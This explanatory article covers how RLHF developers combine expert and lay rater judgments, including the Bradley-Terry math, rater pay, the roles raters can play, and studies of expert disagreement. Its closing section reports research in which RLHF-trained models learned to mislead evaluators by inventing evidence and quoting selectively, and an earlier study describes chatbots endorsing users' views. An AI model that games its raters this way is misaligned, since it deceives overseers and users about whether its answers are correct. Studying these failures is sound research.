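# Combining expert and lay judgments in human feedback for AI training

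## How human feedback is collected and who gives it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which leaves it fluent but not reliably helpful, accurate or safe. Developers then show some of its answers to people, called raters, ask which are better, and use their judgments to change the model. Some raters are experts with recognised training or experience in the subject, such as a cardiologist reading an answer about heart failure. Others are lay raters, whom companies usually hire through crowdwork platforms or draw from a product's ordinary users. Many of the questions have no answer key to check the judgments against, and experts and lay raters do not always agree. Combining their judgments involves problems of both statistics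 and pay.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Raters usually give feedback by comparing answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps. First, raters rank the answers. Second, if several raters have judged the same answers, developers aggregate the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, developers use the results to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Developers use a reward model because people are slow. Once it imitates the raters well enough, it can score any number of new answers that no person will read, but it also repeats the raters' mistakes across all those answers.

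Raters often indicate how strongly they prefer one answer instead of just choosing A or B. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Anthropic's early work used the eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model, which removed the distinction between hesitant and certain choices. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

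To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that A beats B a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give about 73%.

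Training starts from the raters' recorded choices and adjusts the answers' scores until the formula makes those choices as likely as possible. Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and seven pick A. Taken alone, those ten votes fit best with a score difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85. The difference would be the same if all ten raters saw a slight advantage for A and three of them picked B by mistake, or if seven lay raters liked A while three experts had firm reasons for rejecting it. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it gives each answer a single score and doesn't account for who cast each vote.

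Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the Bradley-Terry model was originally used to match players in games, and that it is unclear why it should work for answers, most of which raters compare with very few others. A reward model partly makes up for the few comparisons by computing scores from the text, so a comparison of one answer also informs the scores of similar ones. *Lecture 8*, from the course on the same site as Lambert's book, lists ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score: they drift while people are still rating, depend on framing, can be circular when the answers are complex, and have several dimensions, which the score reduces to one number. Even so, Sun and colleagues describe the model's use in reward modeling as common and successful, and it remains the natural starting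 point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to training a reward model, adjusts the main model directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It still needs raters' comparisons, so any problem with the raters can affect it too.

### Who the raters are

Developers commonly buy judgments from data vendors. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, often a long and detailed document covering many corner cases, and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, which serve largely to calibrate the work. Little of this is public, and Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can therefore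 mostly only guess how the leading developers settle disagreements between raters.

Data labelers in Kenya, at the bottom of the market, often earn just a few dollars a day, according to Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026). WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*, a small survey with 57 responses, puts Kenyan labelers' earnings from their main platform or employer at around $200 a month. Most of the respondents had a bachelor's degree, so a "lay" rater is lay only in relation to a particular subject. In Egypt, Raymond (2026) found average platform earnings of $58.76 a month, about 40% of the country's minimum wage, although three in four of the workers relied on that income to pay their bills. Not all of these people compare chatbot answers, since data work also includes labeling images and moderating content.

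American raters can be badly paid too. The median wage was $15 an hour in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample may lean towards people with complaints. Of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Some of the apparent knowledge gap between experts and lay raters may therefore come from differences in time and preparation.

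Professionals are at the other end of the pay range. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform that once mainly supplied volunteers for academic studies. Mercor, a San Francisco company that began by matching engineers with employers, is among the best-known suppliers of experts. In January its average rate was $86 an hour and it paid contractors about $2 million a day, according to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills.'* (2026). By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping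 AI destroy work* (2026). Generalists with degrees fall between the extremes, and Mercor offers them $50 to $60 an hour in its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*.

Pay for expertise also varies enormously for nominally the same work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the platforms' public job boards, compared roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. For medicine and nursing roles in any location, the medians ranged from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI. These advertised rates do not show how many hours workers get, but they suggest that "expert" is a loose label. Prolific admits lawyers with the necessary experience after a skills test of 10 to 15 minutes and tells them to expect up to $150 an hour. A buyer who sees "expert" in a dataset knows that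 some check was made, but perhaps little else.

Experts, however defined, are expensive. An hour of expert time at $300 costs as much as 20 hours of lay time at $15 an hour, so a developer who wants an expert's vote on every comparison can afford far fewer comparisons.

### From comparisons to written criteria

AI companies now pay for strict criteria, written by professionals, for good work in their fields, in addition to votes. 科技迷M (2026), in the Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), traces this change to a worry in the industry that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial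 analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies set out to create one and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write the criteria.

Katya (a pseudonym), one of the workers in the feature, is a former journalist and content marketer. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya which company's model the work was for. The project stopped two days after she began, and a manager announced its cancellation a few days later.

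A lawyer writing such a list of criteria, or rubric, for a tenant's question about withholding rent might give two points for stating the rule where the tenant lives, give one for warning about eviction, and subtract three for citing a law that does not exist. Someone else, or another AI model, can then score any number of answers against the list. Angelo reports that Mercor's contractors also do this kind of grading, on tasks such as financial memos and legal briefs. Experts write the criteria once instead of voting each time, so their expensive judgment can be applied to more answers. But two lawyers may still disagree about how to award the points, and both may leave out something that matters to the tenant, such as whether the answer is readable.

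### A simple model of a rater

A very simple model of rating assumes that one of two answers really is better, that each rater picks it with probability p (the rater's reliability), and that raters make mistakes independently. If three lay raters each have p = 0.7, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. With five such raters the majority is right 84% of the time, and with nine, 90%. On these assumptions, nine lay raters are as accurate as one expert with p = 0.9, and at the pay rates above they may well be cheaper.

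Adding lay raters improves the majority verdict less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose that every lay rater is wrong on the same 30% of questions, perhaps because the worse answer to those questions is longer and more confident. Nine raters then give the same verdict as one, and the majority is right 70% of the time however many more join. There is good reason to expect some shared error, since Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the factors known to sway preference data. Using a single probability p that a rater is correct also ignores how reliability varies with the question. A doctor may be excellent at judging dosage but no better than anyone else at judging whether an explanation is clear.

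Without an answer key nobody can observe p directly, so people often measure how far raters agree. Three statistics are common:

- Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement.
- The intraclass correlation, for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between raters and noise.
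- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce, and it can handle several raters, missing judgments and different kinds of scale.

Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as kappa, equal 1 when raters agree perfectly and are near 0 when they agree no more often than chance. They are easy to misread as measures of accuracy. Suppose two independent raters are each right 70% of the time when choosing the better of two answers, A and B. They agree when both are right (0.49) or both are wrong (0.09), so 58% of the time. If A and B are better equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.16. That is low, yet the majority of nine such raters is right 90% of the time. If the raters instead share all their mistakes, kappa is 1 but their majority is right only 70% of the time. Coyne argues that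 agreement also means less when developers are asking what a population prefers, since disagreement is then part of the answer.

Combining expert and lay judgments assumes that raters report what they think. A payment or aggregation rule is incentive-compatible if, under stated assumptions, raters do best by reporting honestly. A bonus for matching the majority can easily fail this test, because an expert who expects the lay raters to prefer the wrong answer earns more by agreeing with them. Flat hourly pay does not penalize honesty, but it also does not reward careful reading.

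When an expert and several lay raters disagree and there is no answer key, the developer has to decide what the training data should record. For example, a parent might ask about a child's fever. Answer A is short and names the symptom that should send the family to hospital. Answer B is warmer and clearer but omits that symptom. A paediatrician picks A and three lay raters pick B. A majority vote records that B won. Keeping all four votes with equal weight favours B by a score difference of ln 3, about 1.1, but giving the paediatrician enough extra weight reverses the result. The developer could also store the expert and lay judgments separately, or go back and ask all four raters about safety and clarity as separate questions, which might show that they don't disagree.

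## Deciding what the judgments are for

Before developers can decide how to record a disagreement between a paediatrician and three lay raters, they need to know what the judgments are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to answers the designers have no time to read. Under evidence, they tell the designers something the designers may not know. Under authority, they decide, as representatives of the public, how the model should behave, and the designers treat the decision as more or less binding.

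The purpose of the judgments matters when the designers think a rater is wrong. If the judgments are meant to extend the designers' own, the designers can overrule the rater, since their opinion is the standard. If the judgments are meant as evidence, the rater gives them a reason to change their minds. If the judgments have authority, the designers have a reason to accept the result even if it doesn't persuade them.

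Judgments can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether patients find a phrase offensive. A pharmacist may settle the first question, but only patients, or people who know them well, can help with the second.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proposed a simpler choice between having raters apply one belief that the guidelines spell out (the prescriptive approach) and having them report their own beliefs (the descriptive approach). The first corresponds roughly to extension and the second to evidence about a community. A pharmacist who knows something the designers don't fits neither approach well, so Coyne's scheme is more useful for combining experts with lay raters.

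### One answer about a drug dose

Suppose a woman with back pain asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she can take in a day, and mentions that she is taking a cold remedy. Answer A gives the usual adult maximum of 4 grams in 24 hours and warns, rather sternly, that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, which counts towards the limit. Answer B gives the same maximum in one friendly sentence and leaves out the warning. The developer cares about correctness, clarity and an acceptable tone.

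The table applies Coyne's advice on choosing raters, wording the question, and checking and combining the judgments to this example.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the judgments | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which answer better fits our style guide?" | Compare them with the designers' own judgments and with each other | Majority vote |
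| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, which answer is safer?" | Look for agreement | A single verdict, by majority or weighted vote |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most patients find this answer condescending?" | Compare the sample with the population | Keep the percentage on each side |
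| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should a chatbot be allowed to state a maximum dose without asking why?" | Confirm that the draw was fair | A fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne advises against using agreement or the designers' own answers to check judgments that concern a community's preferences or carry authority. The obvious substitute is to check whether the sample of raters is representative, but Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing beliefs about a single item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds.

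### When expertise earns extra weight

On questions of correctness, the pharmacist's vote should count for more because it is better evidence. Suppose the pharmacist is right 95% of the time and each of three lay raters is right 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and there is no prior reason to favour A or B. The pharmacist picks A and all three lay raters pick B. If A is safer, the chance of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4³, or about 0.061. If B is safer, it is 0.05 × 0.6³, or about 0.011. A is therefore between five and six times as likely as B to be the safer answer, even though it lost the vote three to one. Formulas for weighting votes build on this reasoning.

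The pharmacist gets this weight for being right more often, so it should apply only to questions where that is true. Clarity depends largely on the reader, and someone who already knows the answer is badly placed to notice that a patient can't follow it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians found more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The samples were small, and for Gemini the physicians' accuracy ratings rose together with lay trust, so the trade-off may not be general, but it is still a reason to let lay readers judge clarity. A developer could do better by asking them to work out from the answer how many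 tablets they may take, which tests understanding directly.

Lay raters can also know more than experts about some questions of harm. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position can let them know things that outsiders miss. Someone who manages an elderly parent's pills might see a way to misread Answer A that no pharmacist would think of. To learn about such harms, the developer needs a varied pool of raters, but the pool doesn't have to be representative of the population.

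Pharmacists' judgments deserve no extra weight when the aim is to learn what the public thinks. Imagine that 90 members of the public and 10 pharmacists say whether Answer A is condescending. Of the public, 54 (60%) say yes, but only one pharmacist does. With equal votes, the result is 55%. If each pharmacist gets five votes, it falls to 59 out of 140, or 42%, which turns a majority into a minority. Even the equal-vote result is slightly too low, because pharmacists make up far less than a tenth of the population. A pharmacist who has served patients for twenty years may well be good at predicting their reactions, and Coyne allows for such skilled detectors of community opinion. But the developer would then want her prediction about patients, which it could check against a survey, and would still count her own opinion only once.

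If the judgments are meant to carry authority, their standing depends on who the raters are, and being right more often gives nobody extra votes. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature" whose standing comes from random or representative selection and from the designers' consent. Such a group might decide medical matters badly. In response to this worry, Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. On that analogy, the pharmacist is a witness who can explain what an overdose does to the liver, and the panel then votes on how freely a chatbot should discuss doses with strangers. If anyone has a claim to more votes, it is probably the people with the most at stake. Similarly, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Training language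 models to follow instructions with human feedback* that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, the judgments of that group's members might count for more.

Under extension, expertise matters only as far as the designers want to defer to it. But they may simply want the dose to be correct. Coyne accepts that they should then choose raters for their knowledge of the subject, as they would when collecting evidence.

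### When disagreement counts against the data

If five pharmacists split three to two over whether a dose is safe, either some of them are wrong or the question is unclear. Low agreement on a factual question is therefore a warning, though the majority may still be right. Low agreement is also a warning under extension, because raters may have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines may be inadequate. But if 100 patients split 60 to 40 over whether an answer is condescending, they may all have reported their own reactions accurately.

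Röttger and colleagues showed that instructions alone can greatly change how much raters agree. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and its agreement (kappa) was 0.20. The second was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and was given detailed guidelines, and its kappa was 0.78. The third was asked the same question as the second but given only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15. The third group also disagreed over much the same posts as the first, which suggests that raters without detailed guidance fall back on their own views.

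The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is any good. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television shows by violence and worked hard to get high agreement. The researchers put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. A developer who wanted to know how patients hear a stern warning could make the same mistake by defining "condescending" in such detail that the raters stop consulting their own reactions.

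Not all disagreement about taste is informative, however. Some raters misread the question or get tired, and without an answer key their mistakes look the same as sincere minority opinions. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, practice rounds and small pilot studies in which researchers investigate what caused the disagreements. These steps should remove some of the errors before anyone treats the remaining disagreement as opinion.

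### How two early projects mixed the roles

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, which plainly makes the judgments of the contractors they hired an extension of their own. They chose about 40 contractors, partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. But they also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech. That question makes more sense if the contractors were to supply knowledge that the researchers lacked.

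The priorities also changed during the project. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, a much more helpful answer could still win if it was slightly less truthful, but not in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. The same person might therefore have chosen the friendly Answer B in training and rejected it in evaluation. Contractors were generally supposed to skip items that needed expertise they didn't have. Most comparisons had only one rater, so the data could not show where a second rater would have disagreed.

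*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic. The researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and chose their regular raters mainly for how well they wrote, hoping for diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne classifies this as evidence. But the researchers also discussed difficult cases with the raters on Slack, which mixed the researchers' own views into the judgments.

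Bai and colleagues later measured average agreement between raters and researchers at about 63% and called it poor. That would be a serious failure if the raters' role was extension. If the aim was to learn what ordinary users find helpful, the figure is little evidence either way, because the researchers were not a sample of ordinary users. There was clearer reason for concern about factual accuracy. Raters had written instructions to check the model's specific claims, but the researchers did not expect much checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues also proposed that an independent organisation, answerable to a wider set of stakeholders, might one day create such data, which would move the raters' role towards authority.

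### Splitting the judgment

Coyne's main recommendation is that developers split the judgment into dimensions, instead of looking for one role that fits all of it. Each dimension would get its own raters, question, checks and way of combining ratings. For the paracetamol answers, pharmacists would judge correctness and lay readers would judge clarity. The company could decide whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or neutral, since Coyne thinks designers have something like a property right over style. A sample of patients could say whether the warning offends them. A representative panel might decide whether a chatbot should state a maximum dose to someone who sounds distressed, because reasonable people will keep disagreeing about that.

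Coyne also sees a reason for companies to keep some judgments under extension, because this keeps the companies clearly responsible for the harm their models do. A company that credits outside experts or the public while quietly overruling them can appear to have handed them responsibility that it still holds.

Anthropic's project offers some support for asking raters separate questions. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A single model trained on both sets learned to judge both qualities, so separate questions do not always require separate reward models.

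### Difficulties with the scheme

Raters seldom know which role they are playing. InstructGPT's evaluators had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If each rater resolves the question differently, the data will mix judgments made by different standards, and nobody will be able to separate them afterwards. Better instructions should help, but raters may also respond to wording in ways unrelated to their role. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, where any difference in ratings must come from the wording. For example, "boron control systems" may sound more alarming than "boron levels".

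"Helpful" is a particularly awkward criterion because it mixes fact and taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that raters can weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently within a single preference. Asking about tone separately may not fully solve this. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two chatbots, Verity, which advised rest and refused to prescribe medication, and Max, which prescribed it. Participants with less education tended to prefer Max, and those with more education Verity. Some found the advice to rest "too passive", and participants took concise, directive language as a sign of competence. Raters like these could mark down Verity's tone because they disliked its advice. To measure tone alone, a developer would need to show them answers with the same medical content.

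Someone also has to decide what kind of judgment each dimension calls for. It is a fact that cold remedies often contain paracetamol, but whether the warning is worth a longer and sterner answer is partly a value judgment, and a company that treats that question as one of style keeps the decision for itself. Even for a factual question, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election, Coyne would give the public authority over whether a chatbot should answer or decline. Coyne suggests using the same three roles to decide how much each dimension should count. This is consistent, but the designers will usually make the first assignment of roles, so some extension remains however the later work is divided.

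*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides the most serious evidence against splitting. The researchers invented simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, each with three prohibited features. Some raters said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers then applied the rule themselves. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether an item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, with 20 raters per item in each condition. The share of raters whose answers implied a violation differed between the two methods by about 10 to 20 percentage points on average. Raters asked about features generally gave answers that implied more violations, and telling them about the setting did not remove the gap. The researchers concluded that judging whether someone broke a rule is a holistic process that does not divide neatly into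 finding facts and applying the rule.

If the same holds for chatbot answers, a developer who automatically rejects every answer judged to omit a warning will reject some that raters would have accepted as a whole. The experiment used lay raters and avoided features that needed specialist knowledge, so the gap between separate and overall judgments could be larger or smaller with pharmacists. Developers still have reason to ask pharmacists about the dose. The risk comes from using separate judgments to infer an overall verdict, and a developer can measure it by collecting direct overall judgments on a sample of answers and checking how well the separate ones predict them.

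## Finding where experts and lay raters differ

Giving pharmacists and patients separate questions only helps if the two groups would answer the same question differently. To find out when experts and lay raters differ, researchers have had both judge the same material. The two groups can differ sharply, as physicians and laypeople did when they rated medical chatbots. But experts also disagree with each other, so an expert's judgment can't always be the standard for everyone else.

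### Trained and general readers of fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and writers with creative-writing degrees imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers with creative-writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, but none judged their own. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments about which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

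At first the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI text, and the kappa in brackets measures agreement within the group.

| AI text and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
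| Prompted, style | 0.16 (0.58) | 1.06 (0.10) |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 (0.41) | 1.82 (0.08) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (0.54) | 16.65 (0.26) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (0.67) | 5.42 (0.12) |

These odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were, because each one divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. If p is the chance of choosing the AI excerpt, the odds ratio is (p / (1 − p))². A ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers chose the AI text for quality in about 27% of pairs, and 1.82 means that general readers chose it in about 57%. If a developer collected nine judgments from general readers for every one from a trained reader, the AI text would win about 54% of the quality comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to favour the AI text, even though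 trained readers preferred the human text in about 73% of pairs.

The general readers' kappas are close to zero, which can happen even when readers as a group prefer one kind of text. If each of them independently picked the AI text 57% of the time, two of them would agree on only about half the pairs and kappa would be about zero, but the preference would be obvious across thousands of judgments. One general reader's vote is still very weak evidence about a particular pair of excerpts. The trained readers agreed much more, which suggests that they shared standards, perhaps learned in similar writing programmes.

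Clichés explain a little of the difference. Trained readers chose a prompted excerpt less often the more machine-like an AI-detection program rated it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers were much less sensitive to the same signs. Fine-tuning mostly removed these signs, and both groups then preferred the AI text. Trained readers chose it for quality in 58% of pairs and general readers in 70%, so some of the gap remained.

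### Lay raters and clinicians on emotional support

Fiction has no correct answers, so neither group of readers was wrong. In an experiment reported in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), lay raters may have missed something more definite. GPT-5.6 answered 30 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, once without a role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters used versions of the same checklist to look for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's account of it, for example by agreeing that a friend who cancelled dinner must be selfish.

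Both clinicians coded 60 of the 90 replies, and each reply had about three lay raters. The lay majority found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both clinicians had marked (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both clinicians saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters also found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend replies generally contained more endorsement. Asking lay raters which reply is more helpful would therefore do little to train a model not to endorse whatever users believe.

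Endorsement isn't always bad, because sometimes the friend really was selfish. Chi and colleagues also did not measure how the replies affected anyone. The clinicians' ratings of endorsement are a weak standard for judging lay raters, because the clinicians agreed with each other much less on endorsement (weighted kappa of 0.40) than on soothing (0.80). Endorsement was also the behaviour that lay raters judged least consistently.

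### When experts disagree with each other

Psychiatrists disagreed even more in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three certified psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.22–0.56.

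Some of the psychiatrists' widest disagreements were on topics where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their scores deviated from their average by 0.598 points for responses at risk of supporting suicidal thoughts and by 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, although responses at risk of reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher deviation, at 0.602. The differences between topics are fairly small on a five-point scale.

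In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail to encourage that. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know. The experts disagreed most over "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that averaging the scores doesn't represent any expert's clinical judgment.

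The interviews make this reading plausible, but only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study cannot separate the effect of a clinical philosophy from that of one person's strictness. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. The scoring scheme was also new, and the paper describes a 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful score on the harm scales in another. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The researchers call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

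The low correlations also make the problem look worse than it is for training on comparisons, because this form of the intraclass correlation counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. If Expert A gives two responses a 5 and a 4 and Expert C gives them a 3 and a 2, their scores differ but they prefer the same response. Using comparisons wouldn't solve the problem for the boundaries scores, however, because Expert C gave almost every response the same score, and most comparisons derived from Expert C's scores would be ties.

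### Agreement in medicine and code

Physicians agree somewhat better on narrower questions. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers about health, physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, because 77% of all judgments were "yes". Treating every case as having two graders, as nearly all did, gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

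Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians were about equally strict, with differences between individuals accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Asking about one specific criterion at a time may leave less room for personal standards, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm that this was the reason.

Two later projects built on HealthBench's approach. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed with a kappa of 0.51 on 911 items. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions and described their agreement as substantial but uneven.

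Physicians seem to disagree more when information is missing than when the medicine itself is uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out something important, 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians find it easy to agree that an answer should admit real medical uncertainty. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-specified questions would help, but most of the disagreement would remain.

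Experienced programmers can disagree about which code they prefer almost as much as if they were choosing at random. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 73 programmers on 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The solutions in each pair differed in one respect, such as how many explanatory comments the code had or how much it was divided into functions. Three programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Any two of them differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had chosen scores at random. For pairs that differed in comments, the average gap was 1.93, although all the programmers had passed a test that included identifying which of two programs had more comments.

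Giving programmers' votes extra weight would not settle how many comments a model should write, because programmers know the relevant facts and still prefer different amounts. It would make more sense to let users choose. Some of the disagreement about efficiency arose because the task did not specify whether the average case or the worst case mattered, so programmers could consider either.

Experts find whole research reports hard to compare too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared the same pair of AI-written reports agreed with each other only 58% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

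### What lay raters reward instead of correctness

Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer may rely on how it looks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Many raters take the same shortcuts, so they share the resulting errors.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could teach a model to exploit these weaknesses. Some evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a passage of several thousand words, and others had ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy but raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. They reported that the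 trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively. Most of the people judging passages were teachers, writers, editors or students, and those judging programs were computing students, so lack of time probably mattered more than lack of education.

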